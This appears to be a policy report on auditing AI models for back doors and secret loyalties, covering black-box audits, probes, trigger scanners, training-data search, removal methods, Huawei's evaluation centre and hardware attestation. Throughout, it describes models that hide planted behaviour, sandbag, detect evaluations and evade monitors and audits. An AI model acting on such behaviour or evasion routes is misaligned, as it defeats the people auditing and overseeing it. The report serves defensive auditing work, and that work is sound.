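The road measurements showed what the cars did but not why. Thompson and colleagues declined to generalise from three vehicles, and Volkswagen at first told regulators that the cause was a software problem that a voluntary recall would fix. The company admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, after the EPA and California had investigated further and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen could not simply ignore that demand, because a car with a defeat device cannot legally get the certificate it needs for sale.

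AI models can also behave differently when tested, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists their ability to detect an evaluation as a general problem for behavioural testing. The nearest equivalent of a road test would be to sample real work from ordinary accounts, with nothing to mark it as an audit. That should catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Testing in ordinary use would be much less effective against a hidden trigger. Volkswagen's cars exceeded the emissions limit in most driving and met it in the rare conditions of a laboratory test, so almost any trip would reveal the problem. A back-doored model behaves well until its trigger appears, so it looks as clean in ordinary use as in the laboratory. Even the Passat, which averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, stayed under it on flat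 road at a steady highway speed. Engineers who tested it only in those conditions would have passed it.

### Auditing models with a known loyalty

When a commercial AI model is suspected of a hidden loyalty, nobody can check the test results against the truth. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger therefore audited models whose loyalty they had installed themselves. The models had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each encouraged a user to take extreme action when the user held extreme views and the action would help one particular politician.

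All three models did have the loyalty. They acted on it in about 70 per cent of test conversations written to meet the exact condition, and in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician.

The two researchers then imitated auditors with five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five static techniques, which use fixed prompts that do not adapt to the model's replies. They asked the model whom it served. They wrote the opening words of a confession and let the model continue. They did the same inside what looked like the model's private notes. They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a piece of text about its loyalty. They also let the model write both sides of a conversation, in effect questioning itself. Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times.

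They also used Petri, an automated auditor developed at Anthropic. Petri plays a character and holds a long conversation with the model, adapting to its replies. Separate AI judges then score the transcript. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level.

| What the auditor knows | Best static technique, any of the three models | Petri's automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
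| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| The activation condition as well | 0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| The principal, but not the condition | 17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Both the principal and the condition | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

The third row is surprising because an auditor who knew exactly what kind of user triggered the model's loyalty, but not which politician it favoured, still found nothing. Knowing the politician's name helped more than knowing the trigger condition, at least with static prompts. An auditor who knew both had little left to discover, and Lamerton and Roger treat that level as verification rather than a realistic audit.

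The rule of three also applies to audits. A technique that detects nothing in 30 attempts could still have a success rate of about 10 per cent, so a single zero in these results means little. But across all five techniques and the first three levels, each model gave 450 responses without one genuine detection, which suggests a rate below 1 per cent. That limit is somewhat too low, because repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent.

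An earlier online version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows how a small sample can mislead. It used ten responses per technique and reported that asking the model directly never worked at any level. With 30 responses per technique, direct questions worked 10 to 17 per cent of the time once the auditor knew the principal. Zero successes in ten tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent.

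### False alarms

Auditors also have to avoid flagging a model that has no hidden loyalty. When Petri was given both the principal and the condition, the smallest loyal model showed the loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations. A model of the same size that had not been trained to be loyal showed similar behaviour in 14 of 20.

The reason is that the loyalty consisted of helping someone with a harmful request, which weak models often do anyway if the user keeps pushing. In one transcript from the earlier version, the untrained model first advised caution, then complied after Petri replied that the model's ideas were too slow. An auditor reading only that conversation could easily have mistaken this for loyalty to the politician.

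Confessions are also unreliable, because models under hostile questioning often invent hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger warned their AI judge about this and told it exactly which loyalty to look for, but only 71 of the 106 static-test responses it flagged were genuine. The other 35 were false alarms, an average of 3.5 for each of the ten models audited. The researchers could discard these because they knew the right answer, but a regulator would have to assess the flagged responses without knowing it.

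The remedy is to run the same test with a different name as a matched control. Lamerton and Roger did this on the 7-billion-weight model, giving the auditor both the name and the condition. The static techniques indicated a loyalty 18 per cent of the time for the true principal, against 4 to 8 per cent for four other politicians, which is decent evidence of a specific loyalty. But when they gave Petri the name without the condition, its scores no longer separated the true principal from the others.

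### What these audits leave open

In the same experiments, reading the training data worked much better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and asked it to rate how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125 per cent, 1 of 3. These numbers are tiny, but a human reviewer needs only one blatant example to start an investigation. The method assumes that the auditor gets the real training data and that the attacker has not disguised the poison, and a guilty developer would try to make both assumptions false.

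The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own. A better-funded attacker could probably fix that, but a loyalty that appeared more reliably would give auditors more chances to see it. In the earlier version, the largest model's behaviour was also easier to attribute to the particular politician than the smaller models' behaviour.

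The audits were also much smaller than a government could run. They used ten prompts per technique, while a serious audit might use hundreds of thousands. The zeros are good evidence that a quick audit will fail when the auditor has no suspect, but weaker evidence that a long audit with a list of suspects would fail. The more optimistic case starts from that second kind of audit.

### Is a deliberate loyalty easier to catch than an accident?

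Dave Banerjee makes that case in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026). He gives five reasons why secret loyalties, which are deliberate, should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model picks up a bad goal from training without anyone intending it. He does not say that catching a secret loyalty is easy.

Banerjee's most useful reason for a tester is that the list of people a model might plausibly be secretly loyal to is short. An accidental goal could be almost anything, but a secret loyalty has to serve somebody. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials of powerful states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

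Lamerton and Roger's results support this argument more strongly than a best score of 17 per cent suggests. Once the auditor knew the name, five to nine of 150 responses from each of the three models revealed the hidden behaviour. Testing 25 names at 150 responses each takes 3,750 responses, which is trivial for an automated audit. Even 2,000 names would take only 300,000.

An auditor would have trouble recognising a hit. Lamerton and Roger confirmed each one by checking it against the loyalty they had installed. An auditor testing 25 names would get some odd responses for many of them and couldn't check them this way. Some loyalties also produced almost no hits. In three further models, whose poisoned training data was more diluted, the same test of 150 responses with the correct name produced one hit in each of two models and none in the third.

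Testing names together with activation conditions would give clearer results, but it multiplies the work. With 25 names, 100 possible conditions and 20 Petri audits for each pair, the auditor needs 50,000 long conversations. With 2,000 names, the auditor needs 4 million. Even then, the right condition may not be among the 100. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the same trade-off, noting that checking a suspected trigger takes one input, while checking a suspected loyalty takes a set of tests across different situations.

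Banerjee also argues that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so a customer can give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same work and look for discrepancies. The Volkswagen case supports this idea, because the BMW's results suggested that the standard was achievable and made the other two cars' results harder to excuse. Kwon and colleagues likewise advise governments to buy from several vendors.

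Before purchase, though, comparing models can expose a hidden trigger or loyalty only if someone hits the activation condition. On ordinary conversations, Lamerton and Roger's loyal models were almost indistinguishable from the untampered originals, and models from different companies disagree far more than that for innocent reasons. Comparison looks more promising during use, on decisions important enough to justify paying for two or three answers, because the real circumstances then supply the condition. Banerjee doubts that this option will last, since he thinks one company will probably pull so far ahead that no comparable model exists.

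He adds that defenders need to catch each principal only once. An employee caught planting a loyalty loses the job, perhaps faces prosecution, and will find it much harder to try again. This argument is persuasive for individuals but less so for companies. According to Yacobucci, the EPA had already accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices in 1973.

Banerjee's other two reasons have little to do with testing answers. First, an attacker would probably direct an AI system to do the technical work, so defenders could monitor the instructions people give such systems. The developer keeps those logs, so this helps only when the developer is not the suspect. Second, defenders might copy the attacker's method and learn what signs it leaves, which he calls possible rather than likely. Lamerton and Roger knew the method perfectly and their audits still mostly failed, though they did not look inside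 the models. Three of four teams did uncover a planted objective in an Anthropic auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, but they drew on more than the model's answers.

A planted loyalty, unlike an accidental flaw, also has an intelligent opponent working to hide it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* agrees that the list of principals is short and suggests that auditors could impersonate each one to see whether the model becomes more obedient, but says a competent attacker would have trained against the obvious versions of that test. An attacker who knows which audits to expect can keep revising the model until it passes them. The developer is in the best position to do this, since it can run every published test in private, as often as it likes, and release only a version that passes.

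## What more can auditors find with the weights and the training data?

A developer can train a model to give innocent answers to every test the developer expects, but a model with a trigger still has to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones somewhere in its calculations. An auditor who holds the weights can run the model as often as they like and record its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing each answer. An auditor who also holds the training data can look for the documents used to train the model to respond to the trigger.

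| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive finding looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The weights, and labelled examples of good and bad behaviour | A high score on a particular input |
| Sparse autoencoder | The weights, and a second network trained on the activations | A concept active where it has no business |
| Comparison with a base model | An earlier version of the model that the auditor trusts | A subject on which the two versions differ unusually |
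| Trigger scanner | The weights | A short phrase that changes the model's behaviour |
| Data search | The training data | Documents that teach the behaviour |

These methods mostly produce leads. An auditor can turn a lead into proof by demonstrating the behaviour, for instance by typing a suspected trigger and watching the model misbehave, because anyone with the same weights can repeat the demonstration. If the auditor finds nothing, no comparable test can confirm that the model has no back door.

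### Two auditing games

In an auditing game described in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the automated grader that scores answers during training. They then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective had to find it. Their methods included testing the model's behaviour, studying its internals and analysing its training data.

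Three teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data and adds that the team without the data failed. One technique in the game, making a model write the user's next message, required no internal access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) credits the game with this technique, which can expose things the model has learned to leave out of its own replies.

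The result is encouraging, but one failure among four teams is weak evidence of how much the data mattered. The game also included no clean models, so it could not show how often the teams would have reported a problem that wasn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tasks unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting behaviors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

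The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models, with access to their activations, and classified one correctly. They flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two guilty ones. In a second round of 80 hours, they could also retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

### Reading the activations

To build a probe, an auditor runs the model on two sets of inputs, such as honest and deceptive statements, and records the activations, which are the numbers the model computes, at one layer, or stage of calculation. A simple program then finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the two sets. The auditor can score a new input by computing the same weighted sum from its activations.

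Probes can work very well on models with triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a signal. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input, the probes ranked the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. They could do this even when built from general examples that did not include the trigger.

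However, the probe works only when the trigger is present. An auditor who examines a model before purchase and never enters the right phrase will see only ordinary scores, so a probe is more useful as an alarm during operation. Probes are also fairly prone to false alarms. In the sandbagging game, they correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they were also set off by double negatives in models that were not sandbagging.

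*MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate detector against 40 kinds of attack on five open-weight models. Five of these attacks planted back doors in the model, and the rest included jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. The detector compares the model's activations across all layers with those from harmless use. It caught 81.1 per cent of attacks it had not been trained on and raised a false alarm on 0.70 per cent of harmless inputs.

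That false-alarm rate, though low for a laboratory test, is high for a busy service. If ten of a million daily conversations contained a trigger, the detector would catch about eight of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless conversations. An alarm also would not show that anyone had tampered with the weights, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The activations show that something unusual has entered the model, but they were barely better than chance at predicting whether an attack had succeeded.

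The detector also needs a baseline of harmless activity for each model. When Guo and colleagues tested it on an unfamiliar type of attack with another model's threshold, it caught only 5 per cent. An auditor would have to take the baseline from the suspect model itself, so a secret loyalty that is always active would probably count as normal. The tests also left out attackers who know about the detector and design their attacks to evade it, as a dishonest developer would.

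### Looking for concepts inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active "features" from a very large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An auditor can then run the model on neutral questions and look for active features that are unrelated to the questions.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this and other tools on 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses at the end of each run. One group of models had learned to criticise AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder,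 which brought up features about AI governance and criticism of government.

That is a real improvement, but two tools that used only the model's text output succeeded in 15 of the 16 runs. Text-only tools also did better across the benchmark. Ordinary conversation identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, and the best text-only tool reached 58 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Internal tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models where they helped most. The investigator did slightly worse with them on models with the strongest training against confession.

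The investigator was part of the problem. One set of models cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable investigators may narrow this gap. The finding is therefore better evidence about how hard the clues are to interpret than about whether they exist.

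A suspicious feature may also play no part in causing the hidden behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper from Inria, studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their results concern how to analyze and disable a known back door, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

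### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually make a commercial model by fine-tuning a base model. An auditor who has both versions can look for what changed. This helps find behaviour that has no trigger phrase, such as including the word "Guatemala" in most answers to requests for a short verse.

That example comes from *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), which describes a two-stage method. The auditor starts with a list of 141 tasks. For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation, and the auditor measures how far the base and fine-tuned models' predictions for each next word in it diverge. The three tasks with the largest average divergence go on to the second stage. The auditor then collects 90 answers per task from each model and searches for wording that appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of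 the base model's.

The method correctly identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models in the main test. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60 per cent of the time, it correctly identified the task in 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the first stage, searching all 141 tasks for recurring words flagged 21 of the 30.

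The method needs no weights, only outputs and the probabilities of the most likely next words. When Sun and colleagues compared the two versions' internal states instead, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for 25 or 29 models, depending on the signal, against 73 with the black-box method. Internal signals found the right task in all 108 models when the researchers added clean models fine-tuned on the same task as a reference. But in the three cases they checked, the best of these signals also ranked that task first in a clean model, so it was detecting the fine-tuning whether or not it was poisoned.

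An attacker can evade the comparison in several ways. When the researchers left the poisoned task off the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. An attack that rotated its planted content through five different names also went undetected. The largest gap for an outside authority is that Sun and colleagues assume the base model is clean. If a developer planted the behaviour during the original training, both versions would contain it, and the comparison would tend to cancel it out.

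### Scanners for triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models that exploits three common traits of back doors. Models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples that created the back door, and they often reproduce fragments of those examples when given only the formatting markers that open a conversation. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model's calculations focus on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes unusually predictable. An inexact version of the trigger can also activate the back door. If the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, for example, its first few letters may be enough.

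The last trait can make a trigger easier to guess, because in some models a single token from the original phrase activated the back door. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an auditor has 50,000 possibilities to try instead of 6 × 10¹⁸, and could test them all in 14 hours at one per second.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It requires no knowledge of the trigger and no retraining. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with a trigger that produces a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Zero false alarms among so few models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. The scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models whose trigger led to insecure code,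 which varies from one answer to the next.

Other researchers have had less success with it. Sun and colleagues ran the released version on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. It flagged none of the 18 models that were poisoned on a task and had no trigger phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the premise that models leak the data used to poison them, using a back door that activates on obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 passages that the model wrote unprompted, one was related to the back door, and that passage would not have activated it.

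A newer approach is to look for the trigger in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a statistical test whose top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary back doors, all in two small models, one of them a version of GPT-2. The test did worse on eight models trained to evade it. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model's weights, but the rule for combining the evidence produced a different top candidate.

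### Searching the training data

With the training data, an auditor can look for the examples that teach a model a back door, instead of the effects on its behaviour. Random sampling works better when a larger share of the data is poisoned. Lamerton and Roger's AI monitor needed only 100 conversations per training set, but at least 3 per cent of the data in those sets was poisoned. The data for a model's original training are far larger, and the poisoned share can be far smaller. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a back door in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

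Suppose those 250 documents are in a collection of a billion. An auditor who reads a million at random has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing one, so the search has to cover the whole collection, and software has to do most of it. This is feasible when the auditor knows what to look for, such as the exact phrases on a scanner's list of suspected triggers. A few hundred documents that pair one of those phrases with the same strange response would be strong evidence. Without a phrase to search for, the auditor depends on filters that recognise harmful content, and disguised poison can get past them. Either way, the search covers only the data that the developer handed over.

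### Do test models predict real performance?

The error rates above come from model organisms, except for Guo and colleagues' figures, which mostly concern attacks on models nobody had tampered with. The way researchers build model organisms affects the results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned their hidden behaviours from documents describing them and had lighter training against confession. The figure was 22.2 per cent for models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and had stronger training against confession.

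*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that narrow training can also damage a model, making it a poor stand-in for a commercial product. The paper compares two models that show the same planted habit at about the same rate, but one answers ordinary questions normally while the other repeats itself. A tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions between layers found words related to the habit more often in the model that answers normally.

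However, the damage does not skew tests in one consistent direction. Wang and colleagues trained models to have demographic biases in medical reasoning and audited 163 of them. An interpretability tool revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, so auditors cannot use them to correct their results. But they suggest checking that a test model still works properly before trusting any detection rate obtained from it.

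*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that tools which find implanted behaviours may not find naturally occurring ones. This matters less for hidden access than for accidental flaws, because a developer's back door would also be implanted. But a developer has more ways to implant one than researchers usually try. Most test models learn their hidden behaviour during brief fine-tuning, which can leave readable traces, while a developer could teach the same behaviour gradually over months of training. A scanner that finds 36 of 41 back doors has been tested on kinds its makers knew how to build, and a developer could use another kind.

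### Back doors that no test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant back doors in some machine-learning models that no efficient test can detect. Auditors therefore can't promise to catch every back door in every model, even with better scanners. The proof does not cover every kind of model, and it doesn't show that anyone has planted such a back door in a commercial language model.

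Two of the same researchers later helped to work out a reply in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The paper's example is a tax agency that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest supplier. The supplier sells tax evaders tiny changes to their returns, such as "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street", that make the detector approve them. The agency cannot find the back door, but it might still be able to remove it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

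Their simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three calculations are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, without learning which sums were bad.

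Some of the defences for machine-learning models apply the same idea, and they don't require the weights. They run the model only on randomly chosen ordinary inputs and work out the answer to the real input from the outputs. An attacker who has tampered with one particular tax return gains nothing, because the model never receives that return.

The guarantee holds only if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The model must also be accurate on average. The guarantee does not assume that the supplier is honest, which is a considerable strength. But nobody has such a formula for a good intelligence summary or secure code, so the proof does not extend to what people use language models for. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that practical versions may follow.

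### Attempts at removal in language models

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove back doors. Microsoft notes that Anthropic's researchers tried a range of such methods on sleeper agents without success. More specialised methods have done better.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to ignore one known back door can also disable unknown ones. A defender could therefore plant a harmless back door in a suspect model and then train the model to ignore it, hoping to disable the attacker's as well. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the same strategy.

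Other methods target the parts of a model that carry a trigger's influence. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes one that removes suspicious directions from the small set of extra weights that fine-tuning often adds. It cut the attack success rate from nearly 100 per cent to under 10. Another method in the report confines a back door to a separate block of the model that the developer can switch off, with similar results in most tests. That method must be applied during training, so it protects an honest developer from bad data but doesn't help a customer who has a finished model.

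The remaining method suits an outside authority best because it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different back door in each, and looks for internal components that all the planted back doors affect. The defender then suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model to restore its quality.

In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, even though the auditors had struggled to identify those models. This worked only when the answer came from the same kind of task that the model was sabotaging. A customer who suspects sabotage of one important task could reasonably try this, but it is little help to someone who doesn't know which task to suspect.

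After treatment, the defender cannot tell whether it has worked. Researchers check by entering the trigger they planted, but a customer does not have the trigger. If attacks still succeed 10 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Treatment also changes the model, so the customer needs the right to modify the weights and has to test the model's ordinary performance again.

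### What an auditor can certify after finding nothing

How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends on how likely the tool was to catch a back door. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a trigger with a fixed response, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches 36 in 41 of these triggers, the auditor's estimate should fall to about 1.3 per cent. If it catches only half, as in Sun and colleagues' small test, the estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. If the auditor is instead worried about a kind of back door that the scanner always misses, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

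An honest certificate would therefore give the hash of the exact file examined and list the methods used. For each method, it would report how often the method found planted back doors and how often it wrongly flagged clean models, and describe how those test models were made. It would state whether the auditor had a trusted base model and who supplied the training data. It would also list the kinds of hidden access that the methods were not designed to find, which currently include broad secret loyalties that depend on the model's own judgement.

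On that basis, the auditor could certify that it found no back door of the listed kinds using the listed methods. If the customer has also had the model treated to disable back doors, the auditor could add what share of the back doors planted as a test the treatment disabled. The auditor could not certify that the model has no back door. Even "no evidence of a back door" would mislead without the rest of the certificate, because an auditor who had hardly looked could truthfully write the same.

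## How can an auditor know that the model examined is the model in use?

An audit certificate covers one file, which the auditor identifies by its hash. Users get answers from a machine, often in the developer's own data centre, and never see that file, so a developer could submit one model for audit and run another. British officials worked on the same problem with telecoms equipment for about a decade.

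### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre looked for security flaws in the Huawei equipment that British operators were using in their networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff had to pass the same vetting as intelligence officers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, approved the list of products they examined.

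The inspectors had Huawei's source code, the readable instructions that programmers write. But networks run binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Unless the inspectors could show that the installed binaries came from the code they had read, their findings might not apply to the software the networks were running.

The inspectors first tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries in 2011. They failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. But by the end of 2018 the inspectors had matched source to binary for only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could install the version they had matched.

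In its report on 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that, until Huawei fixed the way it built its software, nobody could be confident that the inspected code was the code in British networks. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers could produce different binaries from the same source, and components with identical version numbers had significant differences.

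The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but the disorderly engineering hindered inspectors about as much as concealment would have. An auditor's failure to match a developer's files is therefore not proof of wrongdoing, but a dishonest developer can use a messy build process as cover.

The inspectors had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, but each match was still "a bespoke project" for Britain rather than a routine result of Huawei's process. They also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station, because the four British operators were not running the same software. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records eight satisfactory builds for 2020 and a promise from Huawei to cover every official release of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. It found no overall improvement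 in the quality of the software. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later reported that the government had released no findings since 2021.

### Reproducible builds

To fix this, the NCSC wanted a repeatable, or reproducible, build. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets the same binary, bit for bit. The inspector compiles the source independently and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the installed binary. If the hashes match, the inspector no longer has to take the developer's word for which source produced the binary.

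Ordinary builds often fail this test even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may write the current time or a folder name into the binary, or process files in a different order on each machine. Developers have to remove these variations one at a time. The board accepted a somewhat weaker standard for Huawei, allowing the two binaries to differ if the company could easily explain why.

If both sides use the same tampered compiler, they will produce the same tampered binary, so even a perfect match does not rule out tampering. The board also noted that linking source to binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

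An AI developer can apply this method to the serving code. The weights are simpler to check in one respect, because the auditor can examine and hash the file that will run, with no compiler in between. Where the weights came from is a separate question about training records. But developers often convert a model before deployment, for example by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The converted file has a different hash and may behave slightly differently, so the auditor should examine it as well as the original.

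Someone also has to read the hash on the live machine. If the developer runs that machine, the developer reports the hash, and the auditor is again relying on the company it is auditing.

### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the developer's report with evidence signed by hardware. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and is designed to keep out even the machine's operator. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a design for AI models. With a random number added to prevent replays, a check of this kind works as follows:

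1. The auditor examines the model and publishes the hashes of its weights and serving code in a public log.
2. The operator starts the trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the firmware and the software image that it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The software inside creates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one secret. It then loads the weights, computes their hash and stops if that hash is not in the log.
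4. The user sends a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs a statement containing the measurements, the random number and the public key. It signs with a secret key that is designed never to leave the chip.
5. The user's software checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, checks the random number and compares the measurements with the audit record. It then encrypts the user's question so that only this environment can read it.

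The random number prevents the operator from replaying a statement that the chip signed earlier, when the machine was running a different model. The encryption key prevents the operator from passing the check with a machine that runs the examined model and then sending the question to one that doesn't.

The third step is easy to overlook. In this design the chip measures the software image but not the weights, which are loaded later. The software reports the weights' hash, so it could be written to report the audited hash while running other weights. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the measured image was built from it, which again requires a reproducible build.

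### The same model with a different prompt

Suppose a city council uses a chatbot to advise people about benefits. An auditor approves it in June, but in September the supplier adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to mention the right of appeal. The serving code fetches the prompt from a database, and the supplier never included the prompt in the measurements.

| Item | Hash in the audit record | Hash on the live machine | In the signed statement? |
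|---|---|---|---|
| Serving code | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
| Weights | a94f… | a94f… | Yes |
| System prompt | 3b20… | d815… | No |

The user's software compares the first two rows and correctly reports a match, but the chatbot has stopped telling people that they can appeal.

The supplier could have the serving code hash the system prompt and include the result in the signed statement. If xAI did this, users could confirm that the prompts it publishes for Grok are the ones in use. But a model receives much more than its system prompt, including retrieved documents, search results and saved notes about the user. WhatsApp's hidden notes to its support bot were in help pages, so a check of the weights, code and system prompt could have passed while the notes were steering the bot.

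A stricter design would sign a hash of everything the model read before each answer. An auditor could then request that text for a sample of answers and use the hashes to detect any later edits. However, the developer would have to keep the text, which is bad for users' privacy.

### A prototype for audits between parties who distrust each other

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a common situation in which the developer does not want to share the model's weights and the auditor does not want to share the test questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them. Each side encrypts its material and loads it into a trusted execution environment, where the test runs. The environment releases only one aggregate result, with a signed statement of which model and which test produced it.

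They set six security goals:

- Model verifiability means that the signed statement includes hashes of the weights and code.
- Audit verifiability means that it ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
- Confidentiality protects the weights from the auditor and the audit data from the developer.
- Transparency requires public hashes of the software image, model and audit, along with build steps that others can check.
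- Statelessness means that nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
- Output verifiability lets a user confirm that a particular answer came from the audited model.

The threat model includes attackers who intercept, alter or forge network traffic. It also includes people with physical or administrator access who copy the machine's memory, return it to an earlier state or look for information it leaks while running. It excludes denial of service, which is sensible for an audit but leaves out one form of hidden access, because an operator who can turn off the machine can still disable the system.

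The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a public model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves run on ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI companies normally use. The researchers tested general knowledge, summarisation and responses to toxic requests, using 500 prompts per test.

The enclave produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of using the ordinary processor without the enclave, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that cost. The compressed model also scored 51.4 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full-precision version on the GPU.

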